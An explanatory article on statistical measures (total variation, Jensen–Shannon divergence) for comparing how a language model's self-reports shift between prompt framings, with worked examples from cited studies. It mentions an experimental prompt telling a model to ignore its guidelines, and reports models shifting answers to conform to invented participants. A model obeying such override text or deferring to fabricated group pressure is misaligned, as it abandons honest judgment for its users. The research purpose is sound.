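# Measuring how far an AI model's answers about itself shift between conditions: total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence, Wasserstein distance and the chi-square test

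## What is compared when a model answers the same question under two framings

In research on large language models, a self-report is an answer that a model gives about itself, such as whether it is conscious, how content it is, or whether it would mind being shut down. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) lists several practical uses of self-reports: models state their confidence as a number, fill in emotion questionnaires, and rate their own sentiment in the welfare assessments that Anthropic publishes.

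A model's answers about itself depend heavily on how one asks. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, put the question "Are you conscious?" 25 times to OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and got 23 denials and 2 assertions. Adding an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly produced 19 assertions and 6 denials. A third version, which only asked for one word and no hedging, produced 15 denials, 9 assertions and one answer that fitted neither label. The first shift is obviously large without any statistics, but it is harder to say whether the second is big or modest. To measure it, a researcher has to compare two distributions of answers, and there is more than one sensible way to do so.

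### One answer is a draw

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it usually samples one, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. The same question, asked twice, can therefore get two different answers, and there is no reason to treat the first rather than the second as the model's answer. For this reason, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat a single response as one realization of a random variable and run the same prompt many times to estimate its distribution.

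How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most probable token and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose that "yes" has probability 0.9 and "no" 0.1 at temperature 1, which makes the odds 9 to 1. Temperature 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, so the probability of "yes" falls to 0.75. Near temperature zero, the software picks the most probable token every time, which is known as greedy decoding. The effect of temperature can be mild in practice. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked one of Google's Gemini models 50 times for the best music album ever, it answered *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90 percent of the time at temperature 0.8, 88 percent at 1.3 and 82 percent at 2.0. All the other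 answers were *Abbey Road*. Anyone who compares two framings has to hold the temperature fixed, because otherwise a difference in the answers could come from either the framing or the temperature.

Each draw also needs a fresh conversation. A model's next answer depends on everything in its context, including its own earlier answers, so a hundred repeats inside one chat would not be independent. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, therefore gave every questionnaire item its own context. Martorell and Bianchi wanted ratings at every turn of a conversation, so they added the rating question to a copy of the conversation and then discarded the copy, which kept earlier ratings out of later turns. How the questions are arranged measurably affects the answers. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, collected 10.8 million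 simulated survey answers and compared three arrangements: each question alone, the questions one after another in one conversation, and all of them in a single prompt. For the largest Llama model tested, the single prompt brought the answers about 8 percent closer to those of human respondents than asking each question alone.

With these settings fixed, the model has an answer distribution, which gives the probability of each possible answer under one framing. Sampling only estimates it. The estimate is called the empirical distribution, and each answer's share in it is its count divided by the number of draws. The two distributions can differ widely. Šekrst counted 19 assertions in 25 answers, a share of 76 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 56.6 to 88.5 percent. Rare answers may be missing from the sample altogether. An answer with a probability of 1 percent is absent from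 about 37 percent of samples of 100. Two samples from the same answer distribution also rarely match exactly, so the measured distance between them is usually above zero even when nothing has shifted. This is called the noise floor.

### What belongs to a framing

A framing, or condition, is the fixed wording, system prompt or preceding conversation that accompanies a self-report question. (A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or researcher places before the conversation.) Plisiecki and colleagues asked models to answer the same items under three framings: as themselves, as a typical person, and about their own functional analog of the state described in the item. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to claim distress had an average agreement with distress items of 0.19 when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they answered as a typical person.

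"As yourself" and "as a typical person" seem to be different questions, so different answers to them don't show that a model's self-report is unstable. Šekrst counts a comparison only if the model still gets the same question about itself. This excludes a story in which a chatbot answers the question, but includes a plain question compared with the same question after the sentence "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever". Over ten questions about inner life, with 25 samples each, the added sentence raised the share of denials from 58.8 to 92.0 percent.

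Users don't see all of the framing. Chat models receive their input inside a template, a set of special markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst removed the template and supplied the same words as raw text, denials after the "no inner life" sentence fell from 92.0 to 48.8 percent, and assertions in reply to the plain question rose from 8.0 to 32.4 percent. A study that describes only its wording therefore leaves out part of its framing. The labels on the answer options are also part of the framing, since changing them can shift the answers even when the meaning stays the same.

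### From text to categories

Each answer has to be put into a category before it can be counted. Categories with no order, such as "yes", "no" and "declines to answer", are nominal. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal because they have an order, which a comparison may use or ignore.

Ratings mostly need no coding, but free text does. Šekrst used five labels (assert, deny, hedge, deflect, other) and a program that searched each answer for listed phrases, first for signs of hedging, then of denial, then of assertion. Rules like these are quick to run and easy to repeat, but they make odd mistakes. "There is no doubt that I am conscious" would count as a denial because it contains the word "no". The labels also depend on how much of an answer the program searches. An earlier version had searched only first sentences, and running the rules over the whole stored text changed about a fifth of the labels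 for the base model, the version of OLMo 2 before any training as an assistant. Garcia-Lorite and Merino met the same problem in a task with a known right answer, where a model sometimes classified a borrower as high risk and corrected itself to medium risk a few lines later. Some of the answers were wrong when coded by the first verdict, but all of them were right when coded by the full text.

A coding error does limited harm to a comparison if it is equally common under both framings, but it can create a false shift if only one framing provokes it. One of the framings in Šekrst's study quoted a sentence such as "I am conscious" and asked what had generated it. The program labelled 72 of the 250 replies as assertions, compared with 20 of 250 for the plain question. Šekrst then read all 72 and found that the model was only repeating the quoted sentence, not making the claim about itself.

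The analyst must also decide how to treat refusals. Dropping them is the easiest choice, but it can hide a shift. Suppose a model gives 40 yeses, 40 noes and 20 refusals under one framing, and 20 yeses, 20 noes and 60 refusals under another. Without the refusals, both samples are split evenly between yes and no, so the comparison shows no shift. Plisiecki and colleagues treated refusals as missing answers and scored a model only if it gave at least 18 valid answers out of 24 on each scale. That rule excluded 23 of their 206 models, mainly those that refused most, and they acknowledge that the data are not missing at random. For base models, they restricted the output to the numbers on the scale. This made refusal impossible, so a refusal rate of zero for those models is uninformative.

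"I am uncertain" is a different answer from the middle of a scale. A 3 out of 5 for contentment means moderately content, while "I have no way of knowing" has no place on the scale. For ordinal questions, it is probably cleanest to report the share of refusals and uncertain answers separately and compare the ratings among the rest. Leaving out the uncertain option does not solve the problem. When Kreutner and colleagues removed the "don't know" option from survey questions, 73 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's answers stayed fully stable, compared with only 39 percent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

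### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

Repeated sampling works with any model that can be queried, including commercial models whose internals are closed. However, it requires many runs, and its estimates are subject to the sampling error described above.

When the answer to a fixed-option question is a single token, such as a digit, the model's probabilities for the options are the answer distribution, and a researcher can read them off in one run with no sampling error. Martorell and Bianchi did this for ratings from 0 to 9. The ten digits held 99.9 percent of the first token's probability on average, and never less than 72 percent, so ignoring all other tokens lost little. Martorell and Bianchi then reduced each distribution to its average rating, which suited their purpose but would hide some shifts. For example, a model that answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time has the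 same average as one that always answers 3.

First-token probabilities can give nearly the same distribution as sampling. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on survey questions with four open models, drawing 100 answers per prompt at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, agreement averaged 0.980 and was 0.960 for the worst model. The prompts specified a single-letter answer and included three examples of the format. Agreement can be much lower when the format is less constrained. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the one chosen in the written answer 66.2 percent of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 percent for the largest, partly because of refusals. Those models are old, but newer ones can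 produce the same mismatch. A reply may open with "I believe the answer is", so that its first token isn't an option, or with the article "A", which looks like option A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls the first failure misalignment and the second misinterpretation.

Reading option probabilities has two further limits for self-reports. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options sum to 1 hides any refusal, however likely it was. And a model that reasons in writing before it answers has no single distribution to read, because the probabilities at the answer depend on which reasoning the model wrote first. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) read option probabilities for personality questionnaires with reasoning switched off, and used only open models, which give access to the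 probabilities. They note that their way of comparing distributions would work equally well on sampled answers.

### Three framings of one rating question

In this example, which uses invented counts, a researcher asks a model "How content are you right now, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely)?" 100 times under each of three framings, each time in a fresh conversation. Framing A is the question alone, and framings B and C each put a different system prompt before it. Every reply is a whole number from 1 to 5, so there are no refusals to code.

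| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Framing B | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Framing C | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Asking once under each framing would reveal almost nothing. If these shares were the model's true probabilities, greedy decoding would reveal little more, because it would always return 3 under A, 2 under B and 1 under C, and the other answers would never appear. The full counts show that option 3 has twenty fewer answers under both B and C than under A. The extra twenty are at option 2 under B and at option 1 under C. The 100 answers under B are new draws rather than revisions of those under A, so only the shares can change.

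Whether B and C moved equally far from A depends on what "far" means. A researcher might be asking any of four questions, and each has a measure designed to answer it.

- How much probability changed answer? Total variation measures this, and it needs no order among the options. Kreutner and colleagues use it for survey answers in categories.
- How well does a single answer reveal which framing produced it? This is a question about information, and the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jian and colleagues use to compare models with human populations.
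- How far did the ratings move along the scale? Here the order of the options counts, and so does the size of each step. Schwager and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason.
- Did anything change at all? Both samples might come from one and the same answer distribution and differ only by luck. The chi-square test weighs the evidence against that possibility, and a shift can be tiny and still pass the test if the samples are large enough.

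## Total variation: how much probability changed answer

To compute total variation (TV), take the change in each answer's probability, ignore the minus signs, add the changes up and halve the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P and Q are the answer distributions under the two framings, and the sum runs over every possible answer x. The sum is halved because probability that leaves one answer arrives at another and is counted twice. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, note that some authors leave out the halving, so a published value of 0.40 may correspond to 0.20 here.

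In the contentment example, option 3 falls from 40 to 20 percent between framings A and B, and option 2 rises from 20 to 40 percent. The two changes add up to 0.40, and TV is half that, 0.20. From A to C, option 3 falls by the same amount and option 1 rises by that amount, so TV is again 0.20.

### Four readings of one number

Most of the case for TV is that this simple sum has several other meanings, all of them exact.

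Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability between the two conditions for any set of answers. The set with the largest difference contains all the answers that gained probability. Together they gained exactly the TV, and adding an answer that lost probability, or removing one that gained, would shrink the difference. TV therefore limits how much the share of any set of answers can change. If TV is 0.20, the share of ratings of 4 or 5 can't have moved by more than 20 points, and neither can the share of ratings below 3.

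The same limit holds for averages if the scores run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the mean contentment rating is 0.425 under A, 0.375 under B and 0.325 under C, so it differs from A by 0.05 under B and 0.10 under C, well within the limit of 0.20. Kunievsky (2026) uses this fact to argue for TV in *The Effect of Age at Arrival*, which compares attitudes to gender roles between people born in the UK and people who immigrated as children, using five-point agreement scales. An average would require a number for each option, and people can reasonably disagree about those numbers. TV gives the largest gap that any scoring from 0 to 1 could produce, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which numbers are chosen. The argument also applies to self-reports, because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 in a model's contentment ratings is as big as the step from 4 to 5.

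This argument is weaker if the worst case comes from a scoring nobody would use. Suppose a model always answers 3 under one framing, and answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time under another. TV is 1, but only a score that gives 1 to both ends of the scale and 0 to the middle produces a gap that large. A score that never falls as the rating rises can produce a gap of at most 0.5.

TV is also the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) shows how to make the fewest changes: each answer keeps the smaller of its two probabilities, and only the rest moves. From A to B, the five options keep 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, which leaves 0.20 to move from option 3 to option 2. TV between immigrants and UK-born people was 0.047 to 0.148 on the four questions,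 which Kunievsky interprets to mean that between 5 and 15 percent of the immigrants would have to answer differently for the distributions to match. More answers may have changed than TV indicates. If 100 people split evenly between yes and no before and after some event, TV is 0 even if every one of them switched. For a model, this interpretation is more abstract, because no particular answer was ever revised.

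TV also determines how often someone can guess the framing from a single answer. Suppose a coin toss decides between framings A and B, the model answers once, and someone who knows both distributions guesses the framing. The best strategy is to name whichever framing makes that answer more likely. That means guessing B for an answer of 2, A for an answer of 3, and either one for 1, 4 or 5, which are equally likely under both framings. This strategy succeeds 60 percent of the time. In general, the best success rate is (1 + TV)/2, a standard result that *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) reviews in an appendix.

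That formula assumes that both framings are equally likely and that the guesser sees one answer. If A were used 90 percent of the time, the best guess would be A whatever the model answered. With equally likely framings, seeing two answers instead of one raises the success rate from 60 to 64 percent, and seeing 100 raises it above 99 percent. A TV of 0.20 can therefore be hard to notice in one conversation but obvious in a large sample. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a general formula, accurate up to constant factors, for the TV between whole samples of this kind.

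With only two possible answers, whatever one gains the other loses, so TV is the change in percentage points divided by 100. When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines, the share of answers asserting consciousness rose from 8 to 76 percent, so TV is 0.68. For the version requiring a one-word answer without hedging, TV is 0.32. The second shift is a little under half the size of the first by this measure, although chance inflates a TV computed from only 25 answers per version.

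Unlike TV, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, becomes infinite when an answer that occurs under one framing never occurs under the other. Only one of the one-word answers was neither an assertion nor a denial, and none of the answers to the plain question was. That single answer makes the divergence from the one-word to the plain distribution infinite, but it adds only 0.02 to TV. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses TV partly for this reason when comparing 200 sampled answers with a distribution specified in the prompt.

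### Why the categories have to come first

Merging two answers into one category can lower TV but never raise it. If both answers gained probability, or both lost it, the merged category changes by the sum of the two changes and TV stays the same. If one gained and the other lost, their changes at least partly cancel and TV falls. For example, merging ratings 2 and 3 into a "middling" category gives that category 60 answers under both A and B, so the TV between them drops from 0.20 to 0. The TV between A and C stays at 0.20 because rating 2 didn't change between those conditions, so nothing cancels. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) summarizes as "discarding part of an observation cannot increase the divergence".

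Splitting categories can raise TV. If an analyst treated every distinct wording as its own category, TV would be close to 1 even between two samples from the same framing, because long free-text answers almost never repeat word for word.

The choice of categories can change TV a lot. Two of Šekrst's other prompts asked the model for a diary entry, one as itself and one as a fictional AI. The labels were made for claims and denials of consciousness, so 24 of the 25 entries the model wrote as itself and 23 of the 25 it wrote as a fictional AI fell under "other", giving a TV of 0.04. But 12 of the fictional AI's entries had AI content, compared with 1 of those the model wrote as itself. Sorting the same 50 texts by that feature gives a TV of 0.44. Neither figure measures a shift in a self-report, because the two prompts ask for different things.

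Studies of self-reports use different categories. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) sort answers about subjective experience into four stances: affirms, denies, uncertain and depends. Their opening prompt came from an earlier study by Berg and colleagues (2025), which used only affirming and denying. Suppose a new framing moves a model from denial to uncertainty. TV would reflect the whole shift under the four-stance scheme, but it would be 0 under a two-way scheme that counts uncertainty as denial. TV values from two such studies aren't comparable unless someone recodes the answers into the same categories.

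An analyst who tries several schemes after seeing the answers can therefore make a shift look larger or smaller, even unintentionally. Writing down the categories and the rules for assigning answers to them before collecting any data guards against this. If the rules have to change later, the next best protection is to publish both sets of labels. Šekrst fixed the questions in advance, but the later relabelling moved 11,416 answers out of "other" and 16 into it, and such changes can raise or lower TV. Šekrst released the answers with all the sets of labels, so a reader can compute TV under each.

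### Order and direction

TV treats all answers as equally far apart. That is right for "yes", "no" and "declines", but it also makes B and C equally far from A, even though the probability leaving option 3 moved one step down the scale in B and two in C.

This can change a study's conclusion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 59 economic questions, each with four options, as if they were survey participants, and compared the resulting distributions with those of real respondents. The baseline was a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. Base models came closer to the human answers than this baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons by TV, but in 20 of 21 by the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. The models often got the exact shares wrong but put the probability near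 the right options, and TV doesn't measure that nearness. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses TV for questions without an order and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. That seems a sensible default, although an analyst who distrusts any numbering of the options still has Kunievsky's reason to prefer TV.

TV also doesn't show the direction of a shift. A framing that adds 20 percentage points to a model's denials can have the same TV as one that removes 20. Averaging TV across questions can therefore make opposite shifts look like a consistent effect. If a framing raises denials by 30 points on one question and lowers them by 30 on another, the average TV is 0.30, but the average change in denials is zero.

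The remedy is to report the signed change for each answer next to TV. It costs nothing, since the changes are already in the formula. Here are Šekrst's two altered versions of "Are you conscious?", compared with the plain question, in percentage points:

| Version | Asserts | Denies | Other | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore guidelines, answer plainly | +68 | −68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| One word, no hedging | +28 | −32 | +4 | 0.32 |

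The gains in each row add up to the TV, and so do the losses. In the second row, nearly all the probability that left denial went to assertion, and hardly any went to answers that fitted neither label. You can't tell this from the TV of 0.32 alone.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested many families of models on two versions of a choice between options A and B, and counted replies that didn't comply as a third category, C. It reports the shares of all three categories as well as the signed change towards B. Nearly every family moved towards B under the second version, while DeepSeek's models barely moved. The full shares also show that most of the movement was between A and B, which rules out the explanation that the second version mainly made models avoid the task.

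### A conformity experiment with four options

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) is a good template for this kind of comparison, although its questions aren't about the models themselves. It adapts the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity study for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Asch's study, people judged which of three lines matched a standard line after hearing several actors agree on a wrong answer. In the adapted version, each question was a sentence with a missing word and four options: two candidate words and two fillers with a very different meaning from the model's top choice.

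A model first answered each question 100 times on its own. It then answered each question 100 more times with a prompt listing the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants, for 100 trials at each group size. The participants all gave the answer the model had chosen less often on its own. Every trial was a new chat at temperature 1. The order of the options varied randomly between trials, but every condition used the same 100 orders. Otherwise, a difference in the orders could look like an effect of the group, since models can favour an option for its position.

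The main measure was the conformity shift, the change in the share of answers that matched the group's. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used a Fisher exact test on each shift to check whether anything had changed at all. Because they ran many tests for each model and sentence, some would come out positive by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. When both candidates were words the model had produced unprompted in at least 5 percent of its answers, the average shift grew from 22 percentage points with one participant to 49 with ten. When the group chose a word far in meaning from the model's favourite, the average shift was zero or close to it.

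They also computed TV over all four options, and it was within 0.02 of the size of the simple shift in 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons, because the models picked a filler in only 583 of 197,976 trials. Nearly all answers therefore fell on two options, and with two options TV is just the percentage-point change without its sign. A researcher whose model answers a self-report question only with yes or no can report the change in the share of yeses and leave TV out.

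TV was more useful in the remaining 20 comparisons, which all came from two of the ten sentences. In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol saw ten participants choose "necessary" to describe the destruction of a rainforest. Its share of "necessary" didn't change, so the conformity shift was 0, but TV was 0.21 because about a fifth of the probability moved among the other three options. By the largest-difference reading, TV is never smaller than the change in any one answer, so a TV well above that change is a sign that probability also moved among the other answers.

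Two other results from the study show why the sign of a shift matters. When five participants chose "decayed" for a sentence about a bridge, GPT-6 Sol's rate of choosing that word rose by 41 points, with a TV of about 0.41. When five participants chose "deserted" for a sentence about an art gallery, Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate of choosing that word fell by 41 points, from 43 percent when it answered alone to 2 percent, with a TV of 0.43.

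## Jensen–Shannon divergence: how well an answer reveals the framing

When total variation (TV) is 0.20, someone who sees one answer can guess which of two equally likely framings produced it 60 percent of the time. The guesser could reach that rate by being slightly better than even on every answer, or by being certain on a few and having almost no idea on the rest. TV is the same in both cases, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) distinguishes them because it measures how much information one answer carries about the framing. JSD is a repaired version of an older measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

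### Kullback–Leibler divergence and the midpoint

To compute the KL divergence from P to Q, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under P than under Q, and average these logarithms over the answers that P produces:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits. In the contentment example, a rating of 3 is twice as likely under framing A as under B, which counts as +1 bit. A rating of 2 is half as likely, which counts as −1 bit, and the other ratings count as 0. Under A, 40 percent of answers are 3 and 20 percent are 2, so D(A ‖ B) is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 bits.

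KL divergence has two faults as a measure of a shift. One is that its value depends on the order of the distributions. It is 1.52 bits from Šekrst's plain "Are you conscious?" to the version with an instruction to ignore guidelines, and 2.00 bits in the opposite direction.

The other, more serious fault is that one reply of a kind that never occurs under the other framing makes the divergence infinite, as Šekrst's one-word version showed. In one sense this is right, since such a reply proves which framing produced it. But zeros are common in small samples, and replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't help much, because the result then depends on the number chosen. That one reply adds 0.21 bits if the zero is replaced with 0.001, and 0.61 bits if it is replaced with 0.000001.

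Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a class of measures that tolerate such zeros. The JSD compares each distribution with their midpoint M, which gives every answer the average of its two probabilities, and then averages the two KL divergences:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

Each answer's probability in M is at least half its probability in P or in Q, so no ratio can exceed 2 and no logarithm can exceed 1 bit. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no answer in common. Swapping P and Q leaves it unchanged.

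For framings A and B, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The midpoint gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 to the ratings from 1 to 5.
2. From A to the midpoint, rating 2 contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) = −0.117 and rating 3 contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) = 0.166. The other ratings contribute nothing, so the sum is 0.049 bits.
3. From B to the midpoint, ratings 2 and 3 trade places and the sum is again 0.049 bits.
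4. The average of the two, 0.049 bits, is the JSD.

The calculation for A and C has the same numbers as the one for A and B, with rating 1 in place of rating 2. Like TV, the JSD ignores the order of the options, so B and C come out equally far from A.

### What one answer gives away

Suppose a fair coin toss decides between framings A and B. Before seeing an answer, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the framing. A rating of 1, 4 or 5 leaves that unchanged. After a rating of 2, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of B, and the uncertainty falls by 0.082 bits to 0.918. A rating of 3 reduces it by the same amount, with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A. Ratings of 2 and 3 make up 60 percent of all answers, so the average reduction is 0.6 × 0.082 = 0.049 bits, which is the JSD again. This average reduction is the mutual information between the answer and the framing.

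*Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) describes the same quantity as a transmission rate. Suppose a sender can choose only the framing and a receiver sees only the model's answers. At 0.049 bits per answer, the sender needs about 20 answers to reliably send each yes or no in a long message, even with the best code.

TV and JSD describe the same guessing game with different scoring. *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2009) shows that TV corresponds to counting wrong guesses, while JSD corresponds to logistic loss, which depends on how much probability the guesser gave to the correct framing. Under logistic loss, a guesser gets credit for justified certainty.

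TV and JSD differ most for rare answers. If the rate of "yes" rises from 50 percent under one framing to 52 percent under another, TV is 0.02 and an observer's best guess of the framing is right 51 percent of the time. A rise from 0 to 2 percent gives the same two figures. But the JSD is about 0.0003 bits for the first shift and 0.010 bits for the second, roughly 35 times as much. In the first case, the observer is about 51 percent sure of the framing after either answer. In the second, a "yes" identifies the framing with certainty, but a "no" leaves the observer only slightly more than 50 percent sure.

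### Rare answers, real and mistaken

The JSD is a sum with one term for each answer, so an analyst can see where it comes from. These are the terms for Šekrst's plain question and the version requiring one word without hedging:

| Answer | Plain | One word | Part of TV | Part of JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts | 8% | 36% | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| Denies | 92% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.024 |
| Other | 0% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.020 |
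| Total | | | 0.32 | 0.114 |

The share of denials changed the most, but denials add only slightly more to the JSD than the single reply under "other". Denials were common under both framings, so a denial is weak evidence of which framing was used. An answer that occurs under only one framing adds half its probability to both the TV and the JSD. For the "other" reply, that amount is 6 percent of the TV but 18 percent of the JSD.

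This sensitivity is useful when the appearance of a new answer matters more than its frequency. Suppose a model never claims to be suffering in 100 answers to a plain question, but does so twice in 100 after some system prompt. To a researcher who studies model welfare, that shift matters more than one from 50 such claims to 52, and its JSD is also larger. But the JSD would still be 0.010 bits if the two new answers were about the weather. A researcher who already knows to look for claims of suffering should report their rate directly. The JSD is more helpful for screening many questions and framings when nobody knows in advance which unusual answers will appear.

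The same property magnifies mistakes in coding. If a keyword program mislabels two denials in 100 as claims of suffering, and does so under only one framing, the JSD is 0.010 bits even though the model's answers have not shifted. A real rise in "yes" answers from 50 to about 62 percent would produce the same value. Rare answers are quick to check, so before reporting a JSD it seems sensible to read every answer in any category that appears under only one framing, as Šekrst did with the 72 supposed assertions that turned out to be quotations.

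A model may also sometimes give an answer that never appears in the sample. If the true rate of "yes" under the first framing were 0.5 percent instead of 0, a sample of 100 answers would contain no "yes" about 60 percent of the time. The true JSD for a rise to 2 percent would then be 0.0035 bits, about a third of the value computed with a rate of 0, while TV would fall only from 0.020 to 0.015. Garcia-Lorite and Merino found that a small sample easily misses rare answers. After their model was told that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, it named seven different albums in 50 runs and eleven in 300.

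With many options, listing every term is impractical. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to assign probabilities to 300 airports as travel destinations. They calculated the JSD for the full distribution, for the five most probable airports alone, and for all the rest. The last two calculations rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, so their values don't add up to the full JSD, but they show whether a shift comes from the main answers or the rare ones. Changing the prompt produced JSDs of 0.13 to 0.33, smaller than the 0.36 to 0.50 produced by switching between Llama models of different sizes.

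### How far JSD and TV can disagree

Each answer adds at most as much to the JSD in bits as it adds to TV, so the JSD cannot exceed TV. The two are equal when every answer whose probability changes occurs under only one framing. For example, a model might claim suffering 2 percent of the time under only the first framing and bliss 2 percent of the time under only the second, with the probabilities of its other answers unchanged.

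There is also a lower limit. Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures*, proves that the smallest JSD for a given TV comes from two answers whose shares are mirror images, such as 40 and 60 percent under one framing and 60 and 40 under the other. In bits, the full range is

1 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ JSD ≤ TV

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For small shifts the lower limit is close to 0.72 × TV², so halving TV divides it by four.

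| Comparison | TV | Lowest possible JSD | Actual JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" from 50 to 52% | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| "Yes" from 0 to 2% | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| Framing A to B, or A to C | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| Šekrst's "ignore guidelines" | 0.68 | 0.366 | 0.383 |

Within these limits, the two measures can still rank shifts differently. Garcia-Lorite and Merino report both for most of the prompts in their music experiment. They call them complementary because TV has a direct probabilistic meaning, while the JSD measures separation in terms of information. Their results also show a more practical reason to report both. At temperature 1.3, *Abbey Road* originally made up 12 percent of the answers and *The Dark Side of the Moon* the rest. When the prompt described the user as American, *Abbey Road* rose to 46 percent. When it described the user as Nigerian, *Abbey Road* disappeared,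 and albums the model had not named before, including one by Fela Kuti, took 24 percent.

| User described as | TV | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.36 | 0.120 |
| Nigerian | 0.24 | 0.183 |

More probability moved for the American user, but a single answer is better evidence of the Nigerian prompt. Both rankings are valid, but reporting only one measure would mislead readers about which description affected the model more.

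The square in the lower limit also affects how a series of shifts looks on a graph. Garcia-Lorite and Merino varied the user's age from 20 to 90 and found that the JSD stayed low until 60 and then began to rise, which they link to *Abbey Road* overtaking the original favourite between 60 and 70. Part of that bend may come from the measure itself. When probability moves steadily between two common answers, the JSD starts almost flat and then steepens, while TV rises in a straight line.

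Neither measure shows whether a change is good or bad. Garcia-Lorite and Merino handle this separately by naming the undesirable answers and reporting their total probability before and after an intervention. This also works for self-reports if the researcher can say beforehand which answers would be concerning.

### Divergence or distance, bits or nats

Much of the use of this measure on language models goes back to Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, and compared the probabilities an Anthropic model gave to the options with the answers of people in each country. They scored similarity on each question as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence), then averaged the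 scores over the questions. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers towards those of people in that country, but translating the questions did not reliably do so.

Durmus and colleagues compared the model's answers with people's, so their scores don't directly show the shift between two framings. But they give enough detail to estimate that shift for one question, whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent when asked to answer as a Russian would. Even with the other three options merged into one, the JSD between the two framings is 0.51 bits. About 31 percent of actual Russians chose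 that answer, so the model overestimated how common it is.

Later work took up the measure but not always the same version of it. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports 1 minus the divergence and cites Durmus and colleagues for it, although they used the distance. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), "JSD" stands for the distance. These differences are large enough to change how a result looks. Here is the single comparison of framings A and B in four versions:

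| | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| Distance (square root) | 0.221 | 0.184 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and its maximum is 0.693 instead of 1. The same comparison would have a similarity score of 0.951 using the divergence in bits and 0.779 using the distance. Sason's formulas leave out the halving, so they give twice the JSD.

Software is a common source of confusion. The *jensenshannon* function in Python's SciPy library returns the distance, using natural logarithms unless the user sets another base. In one example from its documentation, the distance between a distribution with all its probability on one answer and an even split between two is 0.4645. Setting the base to 2 and squaring the output gives the divergence in bits, 0.311. A GitHub user found that an R package had labelled the divergence "distance".

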